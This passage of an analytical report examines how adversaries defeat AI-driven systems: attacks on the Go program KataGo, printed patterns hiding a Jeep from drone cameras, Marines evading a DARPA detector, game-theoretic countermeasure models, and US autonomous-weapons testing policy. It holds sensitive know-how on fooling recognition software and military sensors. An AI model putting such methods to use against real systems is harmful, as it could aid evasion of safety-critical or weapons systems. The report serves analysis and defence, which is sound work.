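*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two new ones. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the attacker. The second was a program built around a different kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suspected that the original kind, which works from small neighbouring areas of the board, judged large groups of stones badly.

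The table gives the attacker's share of games won. The figures for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
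| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
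| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different kind of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on hand-made positions stopped the attack those positions were based on, but not variations of it. The training also left KataGo open to the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to take one back.

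Nine rounds of repair worked better, and the final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had practised against. A newly trained attacker beat it 81% of the time when KataGo looked ahead a little, but only 4% when it looked further. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports the same figures. The repair made successful attacks harder but was incomplete, since the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games at a much deeper search.

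The program with the different network played about as well as the best human professionals when it had enough time to compute its moves, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the weakness probably came from self-play, or from deep learning in general, rather than from one kind of network. A program that trains only by playing itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes.

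Defending against a fixed attack required little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo. But the repairs did not generalise. The variations of the ring attack look almost the same to a human player, and a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them, whereas KataGo had to practise against each one.

### Other games, 2026

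Published attacks on KataGo seem to stop in 2024, but later experiments on other games have found similar weaknesses. One possible remedy is to train a program against a varied group of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several training methods on what appears to be a two-player fighting game. Programs trained against such groups were harder to exploit than one trained against a single fixed opponent. But whichever method was used, a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against the resulting programs. People also beat the programs fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

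*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied attackers that remove some of the victim's options, mostly in simplified poker. This resembles jamming more than deception, since a jammed drone also loses an option it relied on. An attacker that chose which options to remove did more damage than one that removed them at random, and the ratio grew with the size of the game, from 2.2 in a game with 50 possible situations to 4.8 in one with 5,531. Longer training did not restore the victims' play.

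These games are small, and the attacker could remove options at will, which few real opponents can do. But they show that the problem is not limited to Go.

### Wargames and simulated dogfights

Military researchers have run similar tests on software closer to their own needs. *Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested three programs that play a simple wargame on a map of hexagons. Two followed hand-written rules, and the third was a neural network trained on the test scenario.

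The author first generated 20,000 varied scenarios to find which features affected the programs' scores most. A search procedure then made a series of small changes to a scenario, looking for versions in which a program played worse. These changes cut performance by up to 65%.

The hand-written programs did worst when the two sides were unequal or the opponent changed, while the neural network was more sensitive to the length of the game and to unfamiliar terrain patterns. Hand-written programs can therefore have hidden weaknesses too. Because the search varied the scenario but not the enemy's tactics, it found conditions in which each program did badly but didn't test how a thinking opponent would fight it. An enemy can choose only some of those conditions, such as where to fight.

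Trials of software that flies fighters have used less demanding opponents. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s armed with guns. The programs fought opponents written by the organisers and then each other. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. But the simulation gave the program exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors cannot provide.

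In September 2023, software flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock combat against an F-16 flown by a person. DARPA reported that the flights were safe but did not say who won.

Results in Go are a reason for caution about such victories. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and those games did not reveal the weakness that amateurs can now exploit. As far as public accounts show, no opponent in either fighter trial had a copy of the software and months to attack it. A pilot with five simulated fights had little chance of finding a weakness that a computer might need millions of attempts to discover.

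### A Jeep with printed patterns

Attacks on image recognition face another difficulty, because they must work on a real camera. An attacker who can alter an image digitally can make small changes that a person would hardly notice but that cause the software to misjudge it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues published in 2022 by the American research institute RAND, examined whether such attacks would work in the field.

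The first experiment used a simple program that labelled 73% of small pictures correctly. An attacker who knew everything about the program cut its accuracy to 8%. Keeping the design and training data secret helped only a little, because an attacker who had to build a substitute to practise on still cut accuracy to 18%.

They then attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patterns to hide the vehicle from three recognition programs, assuming that the attacker knew those programs completely. In digital tests the patterns reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors the patterns confused the software at low heights but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out their details. A pattern meant to fool a high-flying aircraft's camera might have to be the size of a football field.

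The study adds that the software would still detect a moving vehicle even if the pattern worked in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, it would recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the pattern's failures are spread evenly, but successive frames look almost alike, so the software could miss the vehicle for much longer.

The result matters differently for surveillance aircraft and attack drones. A surveillance aircraft can keep watching, and a person can check what the software finds. An attack drone flies towards its target, so it comes close enough for a small pattern to work, but that may happen too late to matter. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 100 feet in about one second. A larger pattern or a sharper camera would allow the pattern to work from further away.

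Simple disruptions sometimes worked as well as sophisticated attacks. Speaker-identification software was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a small loss of recording quality to 32%. In simulated radar images, metal reflectors on vehicles cut the recognition score from 57% to 32%, but retraining on images that included reflectors raised it back to 56%.

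The researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a threat to American forces than academic work implies, partly because a pattern that fools a camera does nothing to a radar. Small attack drones usually rely on one camera, so they lack this protection. Several sensors can also fail together, and the study cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement.

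The study did not test decoys, which may be the more serious threat to a drone that picks its own targets.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known test against people who could adapt comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that gave infantry squads sensors and robots to warn them of approaching enemies. The programme's manager, Phil Root, described the test to the writer Paul Scharre, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the account in Scharre's 2023 book.

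For six days a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system so it could learn to recognise people. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the robot without being detected would win. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped. Root said the system detected none of the eight Marines.

If the attempts had been independent, eight successes in eight attempts would give 95% confidence that such tricks work at least 69% of the time. But two Marines shared a box, so the attempts were not independent. The account also doesn't include how often the system detected people who walked up normally that day, so it is hard to tell whether the Marines fooled a good detector or the detector was poor.

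The story seems to rest on Root's memory alone, but he managed the programme and had no obvious reason to invent a story that made it look bad. DARPA (2019) announced a field test of Squad X with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, in July 2019, which may have been the same exercise. In AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, Root doesn't mention the box or the tree, but he describes another experiment, in which software on drones tried to identify Marines in different camouflage uniforms, some of which worked well.

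Scharre cautioned that the test did not show what such software could do by 2023. A detector trained on many more kinds of movement would probably recognise a somersaulting man. The more lasting lesson is that motivated Marines could beat the system after watching it for a week, without a computer or a copy of the software.

DARPA has also paid for work on defences. Its GARD programme, announced in 2019, developed ways to protect learned systems against deception and public software for testing those protections. A newer programme, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks military AI as an enemy would. GARD's public results are mostly tools and laboratory tests, not measurements of how weapons in service perform. If SABER produces such measurements, they will probably stay secret, as missile performance against jamming usually does.

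### How far the comparison with flares and decoys holds

The Marines' test resembles the AIM-9P missile's failure against Soviet flares. In both cases, something outside the engineers' examples defeated the system, and its opponents didn't need to know how the system worked.

The attacks on KataGo are more like Window, the metal strips that the British cut to match German radar. In both cases, the attacker found a specific weakness by studying the system, and random behaviour would not have worked. The simulated runner almost always beat opponents that moved at random but lost to one that had searched for its weakness. Trials under random or merely unusual conditions can therefore make a system look reliable when a determined enemy could defeat it.

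The attackers in these experiments had advantages that an army seldom has. They could play as many games as they liked and lose without consequence, against a victim that never changed. A tank crew whose disguise fails may not get a second attempt. But armies capture equipment, as the British did in the Bruneval raid, and both sides in Ukraine collect fallen drones. An army that recovers a drone with its software intact could test disguises against it thousands of times without risking a crew. Encrypting or erasing the software would make this harder.

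The fixed rules of Go, however, limited the attacker to placing stones or passing, whereas an enemy can use smoke, nets, gunfire or a kind of decoy that no tester has thought of. Go programs also see the board perfectly, but a drone's cameras have to deal with dust, darkness and vibration. These conditions make the drone less reliable but can also spoil a carefully designed deception, as the experiment with printed patterns on the Jeep showed.

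Software is quicker to repair than a missile. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an army could develop an update in days or weeks and send it out within hours. They could not estimate how long it would take to notice the attack, which depended on luck and how often people checked. KataGo gave almost no warning, since it calculated that it was almost sure to win until just before it lost. A drone fooled in the same way could report high confidence in the wrong target. If it was flying without a radio link, its owners would learn only that it had not come back.

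## Theory: why the enemy's reply depends on the weapon

The attackers who beat the Go program KataGo studied it first. In war, too, the enemy usually sees a weapon before choosing a reply, and this alone can make a test score misleading. The score is an average over conditions that the testers chose. Suppose a satellite-guided missile has a kill probability per shot of 0.8 without jamming and 0.1 with it. If the testers jam one trial in ten, the missile scores 0.73. An enemy who learns how the missile finds its target will jam every shot, and the kill probability will be 0.1.

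### Two missiles and two countermeasures

Suppose the army also has a second missile, which finds its target with a camera. The defender can jam or lay smoke, but not both at once. The figures are invented kill probabilities per shot.

| Guidance | Defender jams | Defender lays smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Optical | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On a range without countermeasures, both missiles score 0.8. In war, an attacker who fires only satellite-guided missiles will meet jamming and get 0.1, and one who fires only optical missiles will meet smoke and get 0.2. Mixing them works better, provided the defender can't tell which is coming. If a share p of the missiles use satellite guidance, the kill probabilities are:

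under jamming: 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

under smoke: 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The defender will choose whichever is lower, so the attacker's best mix makes them equal. This happens at p = 0.4, where both are 0.4.

The defender has the same problem in reverse. If the defender jams a share q of the time, satellite-guided missiles kill with 0.7 − 0.6q of their shots and optical ones with 0.2 + 0.4q. Both rates are again 0.4 at q = 0.5. Neither side can improve on 0.4 against an opponent who plays well. Satellite-guided missiles therefore fall from a kill rate of 0.7 on the range to 0.4 in combat, even though neither type of missile is faulty.

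The result changes if either side learns the other's choice before making its own. If the defender could recognise each missile in time to choose the right countermeasure, the attacker could get at most 0.2. If the attacker could use a scout drone to see which countermeasure was in place before each shot, it would get at least 0.6.

An army that knows about only one countermeasure will buy the wrong weapons. If it knows about smoke but not jamming, it will buy only satellite-guided missiles, expecting 0.7, and get 0.1 when the enemy jams them. If it knows only about jamming, it will buy only optical missiles and get 0.2 instead of the 0.6 it expected. Even testing against both can mislead. If half the trials use jamming and half use smoke, each missile averages 0.4, which suggests that the army can buy either. But in war the enemy will use whichever countermeasure works better against the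 missile the army bought, so only an army with both kinds can get 0.4.

Morse and Kimball, who had worked for the US Navy during the Second World War, analysed a similar game in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). The enemy chooses whether to use a new measure, and the Navy chooses whether to counter it. If countering is better whatever the enemy does, the Navy should always counter. But countering often leaves the Navy worse off when the enemy isn't using the measure, and then both sides may have to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the book's example, the enemy should use the measure a quarter of the time and the Navy should counter half the time.

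Morse and Kimball also worked out how an aircraft should guard a long channel against submarines that can stay submerged only for a limited distance. The aircraft searches best where the channel is narrowest, so that spot would look best in trials, but submarines would soon learn to dive there. They concluded that the aircraft should move its patrol from day to day over a stretch longer than a submarine can travel submerged, and patrol more often in the parts where it searches less well. Otherwise submarines would gain much more by diving in some places than in others.

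### Reply time and repair time

These games assume that both sides know the options and can switch between them at once. Armies need time to understand a weapon and build a countermeasure, and the weapon's owner then needs time to repair it. Over one such cycle:

average kill probability = (early kill probability × reply time + reduced kill probability × repair time) ÷ (reply time + repair time)

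Suppose an army fires 100 missiles a month, and 60% of them kill their targets until the enemy replies with a countermeasure. The rate then falls to 10% until the army overcomes the countermeasure. If the reply takes three months and the fix another six, the missiles make 180 kills in the first three months and 60 in the next six. That is 240 kills from 900 shots, compared with 540 if the enemy had never replied.

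| Reply time | Repair time | Average kill probability per shot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.27 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0.35 |
| 3 months | 2 months | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 0.48 |

The average depends only on the ratio of the repair time to the enemy's reply time. A repair that takes two months is slow if the enemy replies in two weeks. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Navy during the war, came to a similar view in his final report, which Morse and Kimball quote. He described a "see-saw of techniques" in which the side that countered quickly had a clear advantage.

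The time an enemy needs to counter a weapon depends on intelligence as well as engineering. In early 1943 Allied aircraft began hunting German submarines with a 10 cm radar that the submarines' warning receivers could not detect. The Germans first suspected an infrared detector, then decided that the aircraft were homing on emissions from the receivers themselves. Their air force captured one of the radars at Rotterdam in March and soon understood it, but the news did not reach the navy until September. Submarines received the first effective warning sets in April 1944, more than a year after the radar entered service. By contrast, the Allies could counter the T5 torpedo quickly because a laboratory had already built a copy of its homing head, based largely on prisoners' descriptions.

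A weapon's owner can also react too early. When Allied crews heard about the new German receiver, several squadrons switched off their radar altogether. Morse and Kimball estimated that this caution reduced the aircraft's effectiveness by a factor of two or three before the receiver had done much harm.

To avoid such mistakes, Morse and Kimball proposed continuous trials in combat. Suppose a guided missile has begun to miss more often, perhaps because of jamming, and engineers have built an anti-jamming device that sometimes breaks down. Crews would fire some missiles with the device and some without, and compare the results each month. If 8 of 20 missiles hit with the device and 4 of 20 hit without it, there is roughly a nine-in-ten chance that the device helps. Crews would then fire missiles with the device about ten times as often as plain ones, but keep firing a few plain ones in case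 the enemy changes tactics. As Morse and Kimball acknowledged, results from before and after a change in enemy tactics should not be combined, so the faster the enemy adapts, the fewer shots there are to compare.

### Heavy use and holding back

Every shot gives the enemy evidence to study, such as wreckage, witnesses or a recorded signal, and heavy losses give them a stronger reason to study it. Suppose the enemy must see 300 shots to work out how a missile finds its target, then needs two months to build and deliver a countermeasure. Until the countermeasure arrives, the missile again kills with 60% of its shots.

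| Shots per month | Reply time | Shots before the reply | Kills before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 months | 400 | 240 |
| 100 | 5 months | 500 | 300 |
| 300 | 3 months | 900 | 540 |

Heavy use shortens the missile's effective period from eight months to three but more than doubles what it achieves in that time. The gain comes entirely from the two months when the enemy understands the missile but is still building the means to stop it. This is the case for stockpiling a secret weapon, then using it on a large scale, rather than sending a few to the front as they leave the factory.

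Holding a weapon back can lead to avoidable losses, as it did for the RAF while Window was kept secret, and the enemy may discover the weapon anyway. Secrecy also matters to a side that has found a weakness in an enemy weapon. Morse and Kimball wanted knowledge of such faults kept highly secret because the enemy could often have fixed them easily, had he thought it necessary.

### Luttwak's paradox

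The American strategist Edward Luttwak argued that success in war tends to turn into its opposite. In *Strategy*, a talk on his 1987 book of that name, Luttwak (2002) imagined an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat. He said the result would be "no more tanks", leaving the weapon with nothing to shoot at. *The Logic of War and Peace*, Defense.info's review of the book, reports his view that new technology gives only a brief advantage because opponents always find a counter. *The Paradoxes of War*, Reason's review, reports that he thinks ordinary planning fails in war because it leaves out an active opponent with a will of his own.

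A more destructive weapon can end up doing less damage because it gives the enemy more reason to buy a countermeasure. Suppose a countermeasure costs 50 million dollars and prevents 80% of a weapon's damage. Against a weapon that would do 60 million dollars of damage, it would save only 48 million, so a sensible enemy would not buy it. Against a weapon that would do 200 million, it would save 160 million, so the enemy would buy it and suffer 40 million in damage. Including the price of the countermeasure, the enemy loses 90 million to the stronger weapon and 60 million to the weaker one. By that measure, a more destructive weapon is never worse for its owner in this example, even when it does less damage.

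*Preparing for One War and Getting Another?* (Echevarria, 2010), a study for the US Army War College, makes the fullest objection. Echevarria argues that Luttwak's paradoxes are ordinary cause and effect. An army that advances too far runs out of supplies, and predicting that takes no special logic. He also points out that politics and the enemy's mistakes decided many of Luttwak's historical examples. Luttwak did allow for outside changes that outweigh his logic, but this makes the theory hard to test, since its defenders can attribute the success of any weapon that stayed effective to outside circumstances.

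Echevarria's other main point is that large changes are as hard for an enemy as for anyone else, because armies have traditions, limited money and other rivals to worry about. He was asking whether American strength in conventional war pushes enemies towards guerrilla warfare, and found that most of the groups had used guerrilla methods long before. Changing a jammer's frequency is much easier than changing how an army fights, so his objection is weaker for small countermeasures than for those that require new equipment and training across a whole army. Excalibur's loss of effectiveness does not settle the argument, because the Russians had the jammers before the shell arrived.

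### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers in machine learning have studied a related problem under the name "performative prediction". A bank that predicts which borrowers will default may charge them higher interest, which makes default more likely. Once applicants know what the software looks for, they may also change their finances to suit it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, wrote the expected error of such software as:

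performative risk(θ) = average error of model θ on the data that appear once θ is in use

Ordinary training assumes that the data stay the same whichever model θ the developers choose. If the data change, developers usually retrain, which may change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, when the error function is well behaved, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, β how much a shift in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that is 0.5, three rounds leave no more than an eighth of the original distance.

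According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), economists showed in the 1950s that at least one forecast will come true even after people react to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the reaction.

An enemy's reaction can change abruptly. In the game with two missiles, the defender's best reply is to jam every time if the attacker uses satellite guidance 41% of the time, and to lay smoke every time if the attacker uses it 39% of the time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when reactions jump like this. An attacker who switches to whichever missile worked best against the latest defence will alternate between satellite and optical guidance indefinitely. This attacker averages 0.4 when switching as quickly as the defender, but about 0.28 when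 the attacker takes three months to switch and the defender takes one. The random mix gives 0.4 however slow the attacker is.

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, the result can be poor. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data its own use produces, but another model might do better on the data that its use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they generate never contradict them. A weapon retrained only on its own combat footage could have this problem if the enemy had moved the important targets out of its reach.

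*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats deliberate attacks on learned systems as a case of performative prediction. It also notes that in the basic theory, the world reacts to each model as if it were the first. Enemies, however, remember earlier weapons. If an army goes back to satellite guidance after a year, the enemy will still have its jammers and will probably respond sooner than it did the first time.

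Enemies may also learn to exploit the repairs. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, consider groups of drones that coordinate with little central control. They argue that an opponent with AI could feed such a group small distortions, each believable on its own, while the drones are dividing up tasks. The group might then fail even though every drone worked correctly. If the drones also learned from the results, they would learn the distortion. They offer no experiment to support this, but it follows from how such systems update themselves.

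### The countermeasures missing from the table

The calculations for the two missiles assume that the table has only two columns. Suppose the defender invents a decoy that cuts both missiles to 0.1. The attacker's best result falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and no mix of the two missiles can raise it. A new countermeasure can lower the value of the game to the attacker but never raise it, so 0.4 is an upper limit until the attacker adds a new missile or improves an old one.

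Theory can't identify the countermeasures missing from an analysis. Performative prediction has the same gap, since Perdomo and colleagues expect that developers will not know in advance how the data will change in response to a new model. Morse and Kimball's monthly comparisons don't require a list of countermeasures, because they measure whether a missile still works, whatever the reason. But they can detect a new countermeasure only after the enemy has begun to use it.

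## Official rules and expert judgement: what the record is taken to mean for autonomous weapons

Morse and Kimball's combat trials can reveal a countermeasure only after the enemy has begun to use it. But American policy requires officials to judge, before an autonomous weapon enters service, how well it will work against an enemy who reacts to it.

### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if the expected countermeasures have changed so much that it falls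 outside the earlier approval. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing, because a good test result can go out of date, as Excalibur's did.

Officials decide for themselves how much confidence is enough, and some weapons need no senior review. The directive exempts weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack under an operator's supervision, which appears to cover Patriot in automatic mode. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has picked. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons able to act on their own count as semi-autonomous only because of how the armed forces have decided to use them. These weapons must still meet the testing requirement, but they need no senior review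 until that decision changes.

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first fixed schedule for revising a policy that dates from 2012. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have been made public.

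The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives testers non-binding advice. It lists exploitable vulnerabilities as one of 13 challenges, and its recommended methods include adversarial testing, automated searches for extreme cases, and further testing after the armed forces have accepted a weapon. It also warns that opaque software performs in unknown ways in untested scenarios, which an adaptive opponent will look for. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, adds that companies have sometimes kept the workings of their software secret from testers.

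The directive makes DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, responsible for the standards of realistic trials and for judging whether a trial accounted for enemy action. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying some of its work was redundant. The public record doesn't show whether any autonomous weapon has had an easier trial as a result.

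Later policy has favoured speed. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, officials must grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and each service must accept the others' test results for the same threat. Sharing results saves time if the threat really is the same, but a trial against last spring's drones may be of little use in predicting how a weapon will perform against this autumn's.

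Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. It will also develop a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. By 2 December its leaders had set near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Senate bill would give such a command its own authority over operational tests. The command's testers would know what the troops face, but they would work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

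None of these measures repeals the requirement about adaptive adversaries. They leave less time to meet it.

### Learned systems and the first meeting with an enemy

Experts who accept the same history disagree about what it implies for autonomous weapons. The most pessimistic expect these weapons to fail against a new enemy, and expect those that use machine learning to fail worse than older weapons did.

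Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, argued in a 2016 report that autonomous systems pushed beyond the limits of their programming "may fail and fail badly". ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, built on his argument in April 2026, claiming that a targeting system trained in one place will give confident but wrong answers in another, and that neither the operator nor the software can reliably detect the errors. Its main example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images, which was trained on pictures of Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until the Americans added satellite images taken there.

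People who hold this view also stress that every copy of a program has the same flaws. Suppose an army launches 20 drones, each with a 50% chance of hitting. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 miss is about one in a million. But if the enemy has a trick that defeats every copy and uses it in half of all attacks, all 20 miss in those attacks and hit in the rest. Both cases average ten hits, so the average test score would be the same.

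Parts of this argument have good evidence. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% shortly before it lost, and identical software responds identically to identical input. But the claim that learned systems will do worse in war than older weapons is based on analogy. Nobody has published a comparison of learned and hand-written guidance in the same fighting, and the Sparrow, which had no learned software, killed with only 8% of its shots. Maven's poor start is evidence both for and against the claim, since its users noticed the problem and knew what to do about it.

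The historical record suggests that autonomous weapons are more likely to lose effectiveness as enemies adapt than to fail when first used in combat. Window, the radio-guided bombs and Excalibur all worked at first, and by most accounts so have Ukraine's drones with onboard guidance.

### Better opponents in trials

Another group blames the testers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Maven, said in June 2026 that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to the news aggregator PureSource News. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants teams playing the enemy to test military AI in conditions absent from its training.

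The Mark 14 and the Sparrow support this view, because the Navy could have found most of the faults in each with peacetime trials. Topgun supports it less clearly, because the Navy's missiles improved at the same time.

Porter and colleagues propose approving autonomous systems in stages, a method modelled on how hospitals train doctors. The armed forces would first approve a system only for its least risky task, under supervision. While doing that task in the field, the system would record what it would have done if allowed to do riskier ones. Testers would compare those records with what a person would have wanted and extend its permissions. This would produce evidence from real conditions without letting untested software fire, but it would not show how an enemy would respond to the riskier behaviour, because the enemy would not have seen it.

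That gap is a serious objection to relying on trials. Soviet flares fooled the AIM-9P missile, and a new attacker beat the Go program KataGo even after nine rounds of retraining to fix its weaknesses. Realistic trials therefore protect mainly against failure at first use.

Testers have one advantage over the enemy because they hold the software and can attack it millions of times before anyone captures a copy. A well-funded team could plausibly find more weaknesses in the program than an enemy would, although no one has yet shown this for a weapon. Testers would find it much harder to guess the physical tricks that soldiers will invent, such as the Marines' cardboard box.

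Reviewers must also know which weapons to examine. According to Porter and colleagues, when the Pentagon's AI centre asked weapons programmes to report whether they involved AI, none reported using it, although the centre itself counted several hundred that did.

### Speed of repair

Others think that whichever side adapts faster will win, so the search for a weapon that survives its first enemy misses the point. Ruzic (2026) argues this in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, using the example of the Lancet, a Russian drone that dives into its target. Its makers changed the design within weeks of complaints from the front, while Western programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment. Ruzic also reads the Chinese military writer Wang Ronghui as treating the time Western armies spend on human review as an opening for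 attack.

Porter and colleagues reached a similar view from the testers' side. They want testers to measure how quickly an opponent can find a way to exploit the software and how quickly its owner can counter it, instead of checking a weapon against a fixed list of threats. Those two measurements would give something close to the ratio of reply time to repair time in the previous section.

Supporters of the view that speed wins are more confident than the evidence justifies. Ruzic's main figure, a 77.7% hit rate for the Lancet, is a Russian claim, and he acknowledges that secrecy hides how often the drone fails. The JDAM-ER is better evidence, because Ukraine's own assessments showed that the bomb's performance recovered after American engineers changed it.

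Quick software updates also help only after someone has found the fault. In an invented example, it takes 60 days to notice that an enemy is fooling a drone, five to write and check the correction, and one to send it out. Halving the time to notice would save 30 days, and halving the time to write and check the correction would save two and a half. Detection was the one step whose length Zhang and colleagues at RAND could not estimate. Software updates cannot fix some faults. A drone whose camera cannot see through smoke, for example, needs a different sensor.

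Each correction also creates a new version with no combat record. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 is meant to help testing keep up with new versions by linking operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that a person must review and approve any change written by AI to a function that affects safety. This requirement will slow some repairs, but the delay is probably worth it for software that chooses targets.

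### Autonomy as the answer to jamming

The last group sees autonomy as the remedy for much of what went wrong in Ukraine, because an autonomous drone need not depend on a radio link. Daniels advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor communications or none, and sees autonomous systems that keep following a target after losing contact with their operator as one way to keep fighting. American doctrine has moved in the same direction. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 warns that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, and that a person always takes part in critical decisions.

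Some of the support for this view comes from interested parties. Four technology companies helped fund Daniels's report, although the Atlantic Council says that donors have no control over its conclusions. But there is also direct battlefield evidence for the view. In Ukraine, drones that finished the attack on their own reportedly succeeded several times as often as those steered by radio.

That evidence comes almost entirely from drones whose pilots had already chosen the target. It shows that software can fly the last kilometre through jamming, but not that it can choose well among targets and decoys. ARI quotes Scharre as saying that a person could often authorise each target and leave the flying to the weapon without losing much time. This would keep most of the protection against jamming, provided the pilot can find the target before the link fails. Where the pilot can't, the enemy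 has a reason to switch from jamming to decoys.

ARI accepts that lost communications are the strongest reason to remove the operator, but argues that they are also a reason against it, because the weapon would be operating alone exactly when no one could correct it.

### Who notices when no person is present

In the older cases, aircrews and gunners usually noticed when something was wrong. Gunners gave up Excalibur, and American planners changed the B-52s' routes after three bad nights over Hanoi. These cases alone do not show that autonomous weapons will lack this protection.

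The contrast is not so sharp, because Excalibur shells and Sparrow missiles were also uncrewed, and the crews who launched weapons often misunderstood what had happened. German airmen mistook British interference with Y-Gerät for faults in their own wiring, and submarine crews claimed to have sunk four times as many escorts with T5 torpedoes as they actually had.

The gunners had chosen the aiming point, so an observer could see that a shell had landed somewhere else. When a drone searches for its own target, there is no such point to check against. If the drone also has no radio link, its failure to return looks the same whether it hit a tank, a wooden dummy or an empty field. NATO's pilots had cockpit video over Kosovo and still counted dummies as tanks. An army could send a second drone to film the result, or collect recordings from drones that return, but both take effort that a hard-pressed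 unit may not be able to spare.

The time it takes to notice determines how much an army loses:

weapons wasted = launches per day × days until someone notices and stops

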